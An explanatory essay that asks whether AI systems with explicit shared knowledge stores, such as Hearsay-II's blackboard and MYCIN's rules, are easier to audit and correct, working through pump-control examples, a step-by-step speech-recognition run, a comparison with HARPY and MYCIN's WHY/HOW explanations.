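# Are AI systems built around explicit shared knowledge stores easier to audit and correct?

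## What is a shared knowledge store, and what would make it easy to audit?

A shared knowledge store, also called an *explicit store*, is a data structure in which several components of an AI program record and look up the same information, such as the facts of a case, hypotheses, partial conclusions and goals. Anyone with access can open it and read the entries. Researchers have built systems around such stores since the 1970s, and some developers now use them to coordinate teams of language models. They are usually contrasted with a neural network on its own, which holds what it has learned in a very large number of numerical weights. A person who opens the network's file will find no line that states a particular fact.

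Auditing a system means working out, usually after the event, how it came to a conclusion and whether it should have. Correcting it means changing it so that it doesn't repeat a mistake. A readable store of the system's working notes may make both jobs easier, depending on what the notes contain and how much of the system's behaviour comes from elsewhere.

### The parts

*Blackboard systems* are one family of programs built this way. *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems*, a report in NASA's archive, lists their parts as a set of knowledge sources, a blackboard data structure and a control strategy. The *blackboard* is an explicit store, usually with several levels, through which otherwise independent modules communicate. One level might hold raw sensor readings and another the diagnoses based on them. A *knowledge source* is a module that checks the blackboard for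 a condition and, when chosen, writes to it. The report uses an analogy from the computer scientist H. Penny Nii, in which experts stand around a real blackboard, read what is on it and add their own conclusions. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, identifies the first such system as Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976.

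Rule-based systems have the same parts under other names. Their store is the *working memory*, which holds what the system currently treats as true. Their modules are *production rules*, if-then rules that match patterns in working memory and change its contents. *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (Langley, 2017) compares the entries in working memory to a program's variables, because they change quickly, and the rules to its instructions, because they change slowly or never. Many expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem, have this design, as do Soar and ACT-R. These two are long-running *cognitive architectures*, general designs for a mind whose structure stays fixed while its knowledge varies.

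An auditor can read a production rule directly, but a knowledge source can be any program, including a neural network, and then the blackboard shows what the module wrote but not how the module produced it. The vocabulary that production systems and blackboard systems share tends to hide this difference.

The remaining part is control, which determines which module acts next, since several usually could. A *control heuristic* is any rule, score or ordering used to choose the system's next step. In a blackboard system, the *scheduler* applies control heuristics to the waiting actions. In a rule-based system, *conflict resolution* is the procedure for choosing among rules that all match. Langley traces the need for conflict resolution in cognitive architectures to studies of human thinking, where people seem to recall relevant knowledge in parallel, or very fast, but can carry out only one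 or a few operations at a time.

### One program, cycle by cycle

Take a program that looks after a water pump. Its working memory starts with two entries, "pressure low" and "pump running", and it has two rules:

- Rule 1: if the pressure is low and the pump is running, record "leak suspected".
- Rule 2: if a leak is suspected, close the valve.

The program also has one control heuristic, which prevents it from applying a rule twice to the same entries. In each cycle, the program matches all the rules against working memory, chooses one that matches, and applies it.

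| Cycle | Entries at the start | Rules that match | Rule chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressure low; pump running | 1 | 1 | adds "leak suspected" |
| 2 | pressure low; pump running; leak suspected | 1 and 2 | 2 | closes the valve |
| 3 | as in cycle 2 | 1 and 2 | none | the program stops |

Rule 2 could not apply until rule 1 had written its conclusion. This chaining lets a set of small rules produce a line of reasoning, even though no rule mentions any other. In a real plant with many pumps, the rules would contain variables. Rule 1 would require that pump X has low pressure and that the same pump X is running, so low pressure at pump 4 and a running pump 7 would not match.

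Rule 1 still matches in cycle 2, because both of its facts are still true. If the program used the heuristic "take the first rule in the list that matches" instead of the ban on repeats, then with the same facts and rules it would keep applying rule 1 and recording the same suspicion for as long as the valve stayed open.

Any programmer would catch that crude bug, but a subtler case arises if an engineer adds a third rule that tests the gauge when the pressure is low and deletes "pressure low" if the gauge is faulty. Rules 1 and 3 now both match at the start. If the program still bans repeats and otherwise goes down the list in order, the position of the new rule can determine whether the valve closes. When the new rule is last, the valve closes before the program tests the gauge. When it is first, the program tests the gauge and, if it is faulty, deletes "pressure low", so rule 1 no longer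 matches and the valve stays open. On a larger scale, Langley cites Young's 1982 observation that certain conflict-resolution schemes lead naturally to particular ways of searching for a solution. For example, a preference for rules that match the newest entries tends to keep a program on one line of reasoning until it is exhausted.

### Four questions to put to any such system

An auditor who arrives after the valve has closed, and who wants to know whether it should have, can put the following to the pump program or to any system with an explicit store:

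1. What does the store hold?
2. Where did each entry come from?
3. Why did the system take this step and not another?
4. What changes if someone edits an entry or a rule?

Questions 1 to 3 are about auditing and question 4 is about correction. A system can do well on some and badly on others, so we should specify what a good answer to each would contain.

An auditor can read the contents of a store directly, but needs some knowledge of the modules around it to interpret them. An entry such as "pressure low" is already a judgement, made by code that compared a gauge reading with a threshold. If neither the reading nor the threshold is in the store, the auditor can see the conclusion but not the evidence for it. Entries can also be ambiguous to someone who knows only the store. "Valve closed" might describe the valve, or it might be a command that the motor has yet to carry out, and the auditor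 can tell which only from the code that uses the entry.

A bare list of facts doesn't show where each entry came from. By the end of the run, the list contains both "pump running", which came from a sensor, and "leak suspected", which is an inference, with nothing to distinguish them. The auditor needs *provenance*, a record of which module wrote each entry and which earlier entries it used. For "leak suspected", that record would list rule 1 and the two facts it matched. Someone has to build this in, because the program will run without it.

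Explaining why the system chose a step requires a different kind of record. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of steps a system took, which for the pump would be rule 1, then rule 2. This is accurate but leaves out the alternatives. A full explanation of cycle 2 has to include that rule 1 also matched but the ban on repeats excluded it. In the version with the gauge test, it has to include the order of the list, because the trace alone wouldn't show that a test was available but came too late.

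"Why" can also refer to a rule's *rationale*, the reason someone thinks it sound, as opposed to the fact that the program applied it. Rule 1 is sensible because a running pump should keep the pressure up, so low pressure suggests that water is escaping. The program doesn't contain this rationale, so an auditor who doubts the rule would have to get it from the engineer or an engineering textbook.

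Deleting a wrong entry does not by itself remove the conclusions already drawn from it. Suppose that after cycle 1 an operator learns that the gauge is stuck and deletes "pressure low". Rule 1 no longer matches, but "leak suspected" is already in the store, so rule 2 matches and the valve closes anyway. To prevent this, the program needs a *dependency record*, a stored link from a conclusion to the entries it rests on, so that it can withdraw the conclusion when those entries are deleted. If the valve has already closed, editing the store will not reopen it. Editing a rule affects more cases than editing a fact. If rule 1 required two low readings in a row, it would avoid some false alarms but delay the response to every real leak, including the ones the old rule handled well.

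### Why some expect good answers

Several writers have argued that systems of this type are inherently easier to inspect than the alternatives. *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics*, by the economists Bickley and Torgler (2023), is the fullest statement of this argument in a journal. They complain that modern AI is a "black box", and argue that when such a system makes a wrong choice, people need to know how it reached that choice so they can fix the problem and prevent a repeat. Their remedy is to build AI on cognitive architectures. To design one, an engineer has to specify how the separate mental functions fit together, which means making definite assumptions about each function that an auditor can check.

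They also describe how an engineer might repair a faulty system, first looking for the component that is malfunctioning or introducing bias and then examining its algorithm. A member of the public might only want to know how the inputs about them led to the output. A store with good provenance would help both because it links each entry to the module that wrote it.

Bickley and Torgler say the commitments support auditing "if these are made explicit and documented", which depends on the people who build the system as much as on its design. They also count connectionist architectures, which are made of neural networks, as cognitive architectures, so a cognitive architecture does not necessarily have readable contents. They argue from how such systems are put together and report no trial in which people audited one.

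A bolder proposal, for "safety-first" cognitive architectures, circulated on AI safety forums in 2023. It would split planning, execution and long-term memory into separate components that communicate only in a form people can read, which for now means ordinary language and later perhaps structured data. Each component could be an AI model with tight limits on its memory and permitted actions, a conventional program, or a person, with checks on what each one contributes. The claim is that such a system would be interpretable almost throughout, and that people could change its goals and plans at any time. An acknowledged limitation is that people still couldn't see whatever a language model works out internally but doesn't express.

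The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make a related case for language agents in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Language agents are programs that repeatedly call a language model to pursue a goal, and they store their goals in natural language that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents help with three problems in aligning AI with human intentions, including uninterpretability.

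The researcher Eric Drexler makes the most developed argument about correction in *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* (2022). Drexler notes that large language models have absorbed a remarkable amount of detail, including the first 824 digits of pi, but make errors that are hard to fix. Drexler argues that knowledge in an external store would be easier to revise. If each concept or rule has its own more or less separate representation, changing it is something like editing a set of statements, and every agent that relies on the store gets the revision at once. Drexler's store would be harder to read than a list of sentences, though. It would contain "quasilinguistic neural representations" (QNRs), which are networks of linked items, each a string of numbers produced by machine learning. Drexler expects people to be able to translate much of it, with some loss, but allows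 that in the worst plausible case they could tell little more than what an entry is about.

### Why others expect the opacity to move

A commenter on Drexler's post raises an objection, which they call "conservation of computation", that applies well beyond the post. Suppose a trained system does impressive things using internal representations nobody understands, and it performs just as well after being forced to keep its knowledge in simple, readable pieces. According to the commenter, the obvious inference is that the complicated processing has moved into whichever parts of the system the designers left unconstrained. Training makes this worse because it favors whatever works. If an unreadable representation of the world is useful, training will tend to produce one somewhere in the system, and the more powerful the training, the harder this will be to prevent. The commenter still thinks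 a readable store could give people a broad picture of what a system knows, but not detailed guarantees.

A version of this worry also applies to the pump program, even though nobody trained it. Its store and rules are easy to read, but what happened to the valve still depended on the order of a list. Larger systems have often replaced that ordering with numbers. According to Langley, the early production systems contained very few numbers, such as the order of the rules and the recency of entries. Early versions of ACT, the forerunner of ACT-R, then added strengths to rules and activation levels to entries, and these influenced conflict resolution. Soar now also attaches numerical scores to rules and uses them in control. If rule 1 had a score of 0.62 and the gauge test had a score of 0.58, the valve would close before the test. An auditor could read both scores without learning why one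 is higher.

Drexler replies that the commenter is picturing a single agent with one powerful learning process, able to hide things wherever it has room. Drexler instead expects many separate services, each with enough capacity for its own task and "not orders of magnitude more than necessary", which would affect where knowledge ends up. Drexler still allows for opaque networks in agents that have to act skilfully or converse fluently, with the readable store complementing them. The disagreement is therefore about how much of what decides an outcome is in the store, and how much stays in the modules and in the control heuristics that choose between them.

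## What does a blackboard record, and what does it leave out?

Hearsay-II, the first blackboard system, is a good case for checking how much of what decides an outcome is recorded on the blackboard, because its builders published one of its runs almost step by step. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) follows the program as it interprets the spoken question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" and lists the modules that ran, the entries those modules wrote and the rating of each entry.

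A team at Carnegie-Mellon University built the program for a speech research effort that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded from 1971 to 1976. It answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, and this question is a request to narrow a list of papers to those by two authors. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, and its grammar allowed an average of 17 words to follow any given word.

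### Levels, times and ratings

People pronounce the same word in different ways, microphones pick up noise, and a program's rules about speech are incomplete. From the sound alone, a program may be unable to distinguish "tell" from "till". Hearsay-II therefore kept competing guesses, called *hypotheses*, and modules with different kinds of knowledge extended some and rejected others.

Its blackboard had a level for each stage between sound and meaning. The lowest level held measurements of the sound wave. The levels above it held, in order, segments (short stretches of sound with labels resembling the sounds of English), syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. In a word sequence, each pair of neighbouring words could occur together somewhere in the language. A phrase had also passed a check against the full grammar.

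Every hypothesis has a label, a start and end time in hundredths of a second, and a *credibility rating* from 0 to 100. Links connect each hypothesis to the ones that suggested it. The entry "REDDY, 85, 26 to 52" at the word level means the speaker may have said "Reddy" between 0.26 and 0.52 seconds into the recording. The blackboard can hold many competing hypotheses about the same stretch of sound at once.

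### One question in 39 steps

The program first worked strictly upwards, from sound to words. A module called SEG divided the 2.25 seconds of sound into segments and scored each one against 98 possible labels. Another, POM, proposed syllables, and a third, MOW, looked these up in a pronunciation dictionary and wrote 90 words on the blackboard. Only four of the 90 were right: ARE, BY, AND and FELDMAN. MOW missed ANY and FEIGENBAUM.

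After that the order of work became flexible. The program joined the most promising words into *islands*, fragments that it could extend in either direction. To extend an island, PREDICT listed every word that the grammar allowed next to it, VERIFY compared those words with the sound, and CONCAT attached the ones that passed. The main steps were these:

| Step | Action | Resulting hypotheses and ratings |
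|---|---|---|
| 6 | Form four islands | ARE 97; AND FELDMAN 90; EIGHT 85; SHAW AND MARVIN 75 |
| 11 | Predict 292 words after ARE and reject 277 of them | best four: REDDY 85; ANY 65; HUGH 55; YOU 55 |
| 12–13 | Extend ARE | ARE REDDY 91; ARE ANY 86 |
| 14–16 | Predict 100 words before AND FELDMAN, reject 76 and attach the best; try to extend EIGHT and give up | FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN 85 |
| 17–18 | Look for words before FEIGENBAUM | BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN 84 |
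| 23–25 | Look for words before BY, find ANY and join the two halves | the complete question 85 |
| 26 | Discard several dozen competitors | |
| 27–37 | Try the remaining alternatives | ARE REDDY CITED BY 80, among others |
| 38–39 | Stop, accept the complete question and turn it into a database query | |

At step 13 the program preferred the wrong word. It recovered because it was also working backwards from the end of the sentence. When it reached BY and looked for words that could come before it, ANY was already on the blackboard from step 11. CONCAT found that ANY was also the last word of ARE ANY and merged the two fragments, which saved several steps. About half of the runs with this grammar included a merger like this. The program therefore used the blackboard to solve the problem as well as to record its work.

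### Tracing a wrong word

Suppose the program had answered with a sentence containing "Reddy" and an auditor wanted to know why. The phrase ARE REDDY links to the phrase ARE and the word REDDY. According to the list of steps, VERIFY accepted the word at step 11 from the list PREDICT supplied, and CONCAT joined it to ARE at step 12.

The auditor can already rule out some causes. The grammar did not exclude the right word, because PREDICT offered both REDDY and ANY. The program also looked for both words in nearly the same part of the recording, since ANY runs from 24 to 49 and REDDY from 26 to 52. The difference arose when a procedure called WIZARD compared the words with the sound and scored the wrong one 20 points higher. WIZARD has a network of possible pronunciations for each word and searches for the path that best fits the segment labels. So either SEG labelled that quarter of a second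 badly, or WIZARD's network for one of the words is poor. The auditor can read the labels on the blackboard and check them against the recording.

This is a considerable success for the explicit store. A reader who follows the links and the steps can narrow the search from thirteen knowledge sources to two pieces of code. The builders also used the blackboard this way. *Hearsay-II* (Erman and Lesser, 1978), a report that reprints a tutorial and a retrospective on the project, lists display, debugging and performance evaluation among the blackboard's main uses. Because all hypotheses had the same format, one set of inspection tools worked for every module.

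The blackboard records the rating of 85, but not the path that WIZARD found or its label-by-label comparison. An earlier version of Hearsay-II, from January 1976, kept more of this evidence on the blackboard. Its TIME and SEARCH modules matched a word's expected sounds to the recorded ones by building links there, which took between ten and a hundred module executions per word. In the September 1976 version, VERIFY did all the matching in one execution, using its own data structure, and the other modules received only the result.

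The parser also stopped writing its partial analyses of a phrase on the blackboard. Later versions kept them in a private structure and ran about a hundred times faster. VERIFY might have to examine several hundred predicted words and reject all but twenty or so. Creating a full hypothesis for each word would have used too many computing resources, so PREDICT attached the words to the phrase as a compact list.

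Erman and colleagues list this problem among the system's disadvantages. A common format suited the exchange of results between modules but not the work inside a module, and attempts to put that work on the blackboard either failed or made the program intolerably slow. Faster computers would reduce the slowness, but they would do less about the complexity of the code, which Erman and Lesser also complain of in SEARCH. The builders had good engineering reasons to move the fine detail off the blackboard, and the same reasons apply to any developer who wants a complete record there.

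### What a rating of 85 means

*Blackboard Systems* (Corkill, 1991) presents it as a strength that a knowledge source can be any kind of program, with its workings hidden from the rest of the system. For an auditor, this means two blackboard entries in the same format may have very different grounds.

The ratings are the clearest example. Erman and colleagues describe the scale as arbitrary and their schemes for combining ratings as ad hoc, and a reader can't work out the scheme from the published numbers. ARE is rated 97 and REDDY 85, and the rating of ARE REDDY is their average, 91. The same calculation for ARE ANY gives 81, but the program recorded 86. The program chose the complete, correct sentence over the wrong fragment ARE REDDY, even though the sentence's final rating was 85, six points lower.

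The ratings of single words were also unreliable. MOW's initial list contained only about 75 percent of the spoken words, and the correct words it did contain ranked on average between fourth and fifth among some 20 competitors. Longer fragments were more reliable, but how much more depended on the task. About 80 percent of the merged phrases were correct with the grammar in the example, and about 35 percent with more complex grammars. An auditor needs statistics like these to judge how far to trust a rating of 85, but a hypothesis doesn't include them.

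The firm Bolt Beranek and Newman built another system for the same DARPA program, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), whose ratings did have a defined meaning. The firm measured each module's performance on test data and used the results to calibrate the ratings, which HWIM combined using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. A rating calibrated this way can be checked against how often hypotheses with that rating turn out to be true. Hearsay-II's ratings were useful for ranking alternatives, but there was no comparable test of whether any one of them was right.

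Even the program's builders had trouble explaining a decision from the record. At step 15 the program tried to extend EIGHT. VERIFY accepted NINE as the following word, with a rating of 80, but rejected SEVEN as the preceding word, and the program then abandoned EIGHT. In their commentary, Erman and colleagues write that none of the predicted words passed, although their list of steps shows that NINE did. The program probably abandoned EIGHT because of a rule, described elsewhere in the paper, that rejects a phrase when all the predictions on one side of it fail. SEVEN was the only word predicted on the left. Someone who had the blackboard entries but didn't know the rule would find the decision baffling.

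### Words that are not there

A wrong entry gives an auditor somewhere to start. A missing entry is harder to investigate, because several different faults can leave the same gap. If FEIGENBAUM had never appeared on the blackboard, the cause might have been any of these:

- MOW never considered the word, because the syllables were wrong.
- MOW considered it but kept it in a private list of candidates with lower ratings.
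- PREDICT never ran on the neighbouring phrase, so nothing asked for the word.
- PREDICT proposed it and VERIFY rejected it.

The last case leaves some evidence, since the list of predicted words stays attached to the phrase and the auditor can compare it with the list of words that passed. To check for the second case, the auditor has to look inside MOW. The third is a scheduling problem, so repairing the dictionary or the sound comparison would not fix it.

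The published run contains an example of the third case. SHAW AND MARVIN entered the blackboard at step 6 with a rating of 75, passed the grammar check and went no further. The program never rejected it. A PREDICT action to extend it was pending, but the scheduler always chose higher-priority actions. EIGHT is marked as rejected, so a careful reader can tell the two apart, but only commentary in the paper explains why SHAW AND MARVIN was not extended.

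The list of 39 steps omits actions the scheduler never chose. Erman and colleagues also leave out the small programs that check whether a module's condition holds and the module that recalculates ratings, and they tidied a few minor details for clarity. These decisions are reasonable in a journal article, but Erman and Lesser report that more than 200 tasks were often waiting at once, so the steps taken were a small selection of those possible.

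A full log of waiting tasks would fill much of this gap, but it would not solve a related problem. According to the retrospective, the blackboard had only a very limited way to express how modules had already processed a group of connected hypotheses and what else they could do with it. For example, a phrase might rest on some words that modules had checked thoroughly and others that they had barely examined. The retrospective says this made it hard for the scheduler to judge how much an action would matter to the whole interpretation. A human reading the same entries would have the same difficulty.

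In one respect the September 1976 version kept a better history than its predecessor. It never deleted a hypothesis or revised a rating in light of later evidence, but wrote a new hypothesis instead, so old guesses could still be inspected. However, it responded less well to corrections. Erman and colleagues say one advantage of the design is that a change to a partial result spreads to everything built on it. According to the retrospective, the January version used this ability but the September version did not.

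### How the scheduler chose

The scheduler repeatedly calculated a priority for every waiting action and ran the action with the highest priority. It used three kinds of information. The *stimulus frame* was the set of hypotheses that triggered the action. The *response frame* was a short standardised description of what the action would probably add to the blackboard, and where. The third was a summary of the global state, which included the rating and duration of the best hypotheses at each level and in each stretch of time, and how much processing the program had done since finding them.

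For VERIFY, the stimulus frame included the phrase to be extended, with its time and rating, and the response frame included the number of words to check. The scheduler could then check whether a strong hypothesis already covered that part of the recording. It also used a count of recent processing to lower its confidence in a leading hypothesis that had failed to become part of anything larger. The response frame was a forecast, because it described work that had not yet happened. Corkill describes the same arrangement in later blackboard systems, where each module's author supplies a quick estimate, requiring little computation, of how good the module's contribution will be and what resources it will need. A poor forecast can keep a good module from running, and the resulting error will look like a gap in the evidence.

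In the example, the ratings alone explain little about these choices. After step 13, the highest-rated fragment that the program could still extend was ARE REDDY, at 91. The scheduler instead turned to AND FELDMAN and EIGHT, and did not come back to ARE REDDY until step 27. Erman and colleagues explain that the words REDDY and ANY were not rated highly enough to justify continuing at once, and that the scheduler's strategy was deliberately more cautious than always following the best hypothesis. They add in a footnote that FEIGENBAUM, rated 80, looked better than REDDY, rated 85, because it was much longer (0.78 seconds compared with 0.26).

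That heuristic is sensible because a long word that fits the sound is less likely to fit by accident. But neither the heuristic nor its rationale was on the blackboard, so the auditor has to get both from the paper. Other settings have less of a rationale. The builders gave forming and parsing word sequences a higher priority than extending phrases, so that the program would collect enough islands before committing to any, but they chose the actual values by watching training runs. An auditor who asked why a value was not slightly higher could learn only that it had worked on the training sentences.

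Part of the control strategy was readable and easy to change. Two policy modules wrote goals on the blackboard for how many hypotheses other modules should create in each stretch of the recording. The builders could make the whole program search from left to right by changing one of these modules to set goals only at the start of the recording. The priority calculation remained in the scheduler, though later designs such as BB1 put control decisions on a blackboard as well.

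### What happened when the order changed

In one experiment, the Hearsay-II team tested how much these choices mattered by comparing the scheduler with a version that did not order the waiting actions. That version ran every condition check, then every action the checks had triggered, and then began again. The word-for-word error rate was 29 percent with the scheduler and 48 percent without it. The version with the scheduler also needed less than half the processing time.

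In a second experiment, Erman and colleagues compared island-driven search, which can start anywhere in the recording, with a search that began at the first word and moved right. The island-driven search had an error rate of 33 percent, and the left-to-right search 53 percent. On the utterances that both got right, the island-driven search took 70 percent as much processing time. This comparison is less clean than the first, because the left-to-right search started from single words and the island-driven search from islands of several words. Erman and colleagues also warn that the absolute figures come from different vocabularies, grammars and stages of development, so only the differences within each experiment mean much.

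In both cases, the better order removed a little under two-fifths of the errors. Someone who had only the hypotheses from one of the failures that the better order avoided would probably look for a bad module, and might find one, since a wrong word somewhere would have an inflated rating. But the same knowledge sources could have recovered from that rating if the scheduler had called them in a different order, much as the program recovered from REDDY. Whether the rating or the order was at fault depends partly on which one the engineers would rather repair, and they can't judge that without a record of the order and the alternatives.

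Flexible ordering did not always help. In earlier versions, the scheduler also chose freely among actions on segments, syllables and single words, passing any interesting hypothesis straight to the levels above and below. The team found this ineffective and even harmful, because ratings at those levels were too inaccurate to show where to look next. The final version therefore processed each lower level completely before moving up, and chose selectively only once it had word sequences.

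Two rival teams seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about islands. At the Stanford Research Institute, Paxton (1976), in *Experiments in Speech Understanding System Control*, tested every combination of four design choices on 60 simulated utterances, including whether to work outwards from islands or from one end. Erman and colleagues report that island-driven search did worse than some forms of left-to-right search in the institute's experiments, and that work on HWIM produced similar results. They attribute this to both teams starting from single words, whose ratings are unreliable. Hearsay-II also did worse when it started from single-word islands.

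If they are right, nobody can judge a control heuristic just by reading it. "Extend the most credible hypothesis first" is good advice at the phrase level but not at the syllable level, and the difference depends on how accurate the credibility ratings are. An auditor has to examine the heuristic and the ratings together, on real cases.

A correct answer is also weak evidence that each module behaved properly, because a robust program can reach it despite a module's mistakes. Hearsay-II often had more than one route to the right answer, and in the example two of the four islands were correct. Erman and Lesser describe a simulation, using an early version, in which many modules ran in parallel and the team switched off the locks that stopped one module from changing an entry while another was using it. Modules could then write conclusions from out-of-date readings, but accuracy was as good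 as before, apparently because the change to the entry usually triggered the module again or another module corrected the mistake.

One of HWIM's scheduling policies made it easier to find the source of an error. It guaranteed that the first complete sentence the program found would have the highest rating of any it could construct. If that sentence was wrong, an auditor could rule out the search and examine the ratings and the knowledge behind them. Hearsay-II had no such guarantee because it used a heuristic to decide when to stop, so it might have stopped before finding a higher-rated sentence. HWIM's guarantee depended on strong assumptions about how the modules worked, and it could require much more searching.

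### HARPY

HARPY, the program that did best in the DARPA project, had no blackboard. It came from Carnegie-Mellon, as Hearsay-II did, and started from much the same knowledge, including the same grammar and method of dividing sound into segments. But its builders compiled the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how words run together into one network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours of computer time. Every path through the network is a sequence of sounds forming a permitted sentence.

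HARPY interprets a recording one segment at a time, from left to right. For each segment, it extends every active path to the next nodes in the network and adds a score for how well each new node matches the segment. It then drops every path whose total is worse than the best by more than a fixed amount, so it keeps many paths when their scores are similar and few when one is far ahead. This method, called *beam search*, usually examines only about 3 percent of the network.

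Erman and colleagues reproduce the official results from September 1976. A semantic error means the program produced a different database query from the one the correct words would have given. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows next.

| | HARPY | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | 184 | 22 |
| Branching factor | 33 | 33 and 46 |
| Semantic errors | 5% | 9% and 26% |
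| Computer instructions per second of speech | 28 million | 85 million |

The two programs had the same tasks and test data, and Erman and colleagues regard the results as directly comparable. They accept that HARPY was faster and more accurate. The size of the accuracy gap is less certain than its direction, because one mistake in 22 sentences changes the error rate by about four and a half points.

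They think, but can't be sure, that three factors account for most of HARPY's advantage. HARPY ran so efficiently that it could search more possibilities and keep considering a path through several badly matching segments, whereas Hearsay-II had to discard hypotheses earlier and was more likely to lose the right one. Some of Hearsay-II's knowledge was also weaker, especially about how sounds change where two words meet. They call this an accident of development, since Hearsay-II could have used HARPY's rules. HARPY had also been debugged and tuned much more, partly because tests took little computation and partly because its design had settled earlier. Hearsay-II's team had reorganised its modules only weeks before the final tests.

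The third reason concerns correction. Hearsay-II had readable intermediate results and separately replaceable modules, which helped its team develop and debug an almost entirely new set of modules in six months. But HARPY's builders could find and fix more faults because they could run more tests. For people trying to improve a program, running more tests may help more than seeing each run in detail.

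It would also be easier for an auditor to find out why HARPY lost the right sentence than why Hearsay-II did. Only one rule could have removed the sentence, and the auditor could find the segment at which its path's score fell too far below the best path's. The threshold was set by trial and error, like Hearsay-II's settings, but there was only one to examine. The source of a bad score would be harder to find, because the grammar, pronunciation and word-boundary rules were no longer separate in the running program, and the compiler's shortcuts could lose some of the grammar's restrictions. To correct a mistake, an engineer would edit the source material and compile the network again.

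Erman and colleagues expected HARPY's approach to struggle with tasks that needed more varied knowledge, because everything had to fit one rigid format and the network grew quickly with the language. They still saw compilation as the natural next step once engineers understood a problem well enough and might no longer need a blackboard's flexibility. In 1989 Lee Erman suggested this as one reason so few blackboard systems had reached everyday use. Corkill confirms that in some projects developers built an application on a blackboard, learned from it how the problem worked, and found that they could do without the blackboard.

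## What did MYCIN's readable rules leave unexplained?

Hearsay-II's knowledge sources were ordinary programs, so an auditor who traced a mistake to one of them still had to read its code. MYCIN, a medical program that a Stanford University team built in the 1970s, kept its diagnostic knowledge in if-then rules that it could print in English. Doctors could question it about these rules during a consultation. This makes MYCIN a good test of how much an auditor gains when the modules are readable as well as the store.

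MYCIN advised doctors on which organisms were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. It worked backwards from goals, a method called *backward chaining*. To decide on a treatment, it looked for rules that reached conclusions about treatment, then made each condition in those rules a new goal. When it had no rule for a goal, or needed a laboratory result, it asked the doctor. It stored each fact in working memory with a *certainty factor*, a number from -1 to 1 showing how strongly the evidence counted for or against the fact.

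### How WHY and HOW worked

The explanation facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from the project's own history, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule behind the program's current question. The rule appeared in the programming language LISP, and the team soon realised that an English version would also help doctors. Randall Davis, who later built the rule-editing program TEIRESIAS on this work, replaced the command with two better ones, WHY and HOW.

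*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN produced its explanations. The team composed every rule from a library of 60 basic elements, each with a template for its English translation, so the program could translate new rules without extra work. During a consultation, the program also built a *history tree*. Each node recorded a goal and how the program had pursued it, either by asking the doctor or by trying rules. For each rule, the tree recorded whether it had succeeded and, if not, why. The WHY command moved up the tree from the current question to the goal it served, and displayed the rule that connected them. The HOW command moved down from a conclusion to the rules or answers behind it.

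In one published consultation, a patient named J. Smith has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN asks the doctor whether Smith is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times before answering.

| Request | Goal that MYCIN displays | Rule that connects it to the goal below |
|---|---|---|
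| First WHY | Is Smith immunosuppressed? | 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed |
| Second WHY | Has Smith received corticosteroids? | 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids |
| Third WHY | Which organisms are causing the infection? | 543: in bacterial meningitis, corticosteroids are evidence for three particular bacteria |

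The doctor then answers no, and MYCIN concludes that Smith has not received steroids. When the doctor later asks how it reached this conclusion, MYCIN cites rule 395 and the question about the compromised host. An auditor can see that MYCIN inferred the absence of steroids from a general answer about the patient's defences. If the doctor had forgotten a steroid prescription when answering, that answer would have unintentionally disabled rule 543, and an auditor could find where this happened in the record.

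The record also showed how certainty built up. In another consultation, the doctor had suggested E. coli with a certainty of 0.3, and MYCIN could list the three rules that then raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. Hearsay-II gave no such breakdown of its ratings.

MYCIN could even explain why it had not reached a conclusion, which was the hardest thing to explain on Hearsay-II's blackboard. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN replied that only rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that the rule required a round organism. MYCIN had already recorded the organism as rod-shaped, so it had never tried the rule. It could give such answers because it kept a list of the rules relevant to each goal and a record of what happened to each one.

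MYCIN's explanations of control had a weaker basis. Programmers wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built into it what they knew about the rule interpreter, the code that decided when to try a rule. Scott and colleagues did not try to have the program read that code. If someone changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN could give a fluent but wrong account of why it had skipped a rule.

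### Rule 543

MYCIN did well in several formal evaluations, so its rules looked like good teaching material. William Clancey, a member of the team, built GUIDON, a program that used them to tutor medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), he reports that it was "completely surprising" how little the explanation facility could do for a student. When a user responded to one of MYCIN's questions with WHY, the program always showed the rule that would use the answer. A student might instead want to know why the rule is true, or why a good doctor would ask that question now. An auditor needs the same answers because they can't assume the rules are sound.

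Clancey's main example is rule 543, the last one in the exchange about the compromised host. It has four conditions:

1. The infection that requires treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available, meaning evidence from the patient's history and situation and not from a laboratory's identification of the organism.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

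If all four hold, there is evidence that the cause is E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1).

The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, because all four have to be true. But MYCIN took them in order and turned each unsettled one into a goal, so it determined what kind of infection the patient had (condition 1) before it determined whether the infection was bacterial (condition 3). About 40 rules open with the same three conditions, or close variants of them. As a result, MYCIN first established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria.

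This plan is sensible and worth teaching to students, but it isn't written down anywhere in the program. It results from the order of the rule's conditions. A doctor who asked why MYCIN considered meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial could get only the rule, with its conditions in that order. MYCIN also lacked the facts needed for an answer, such as that E. coli is a bacterium.

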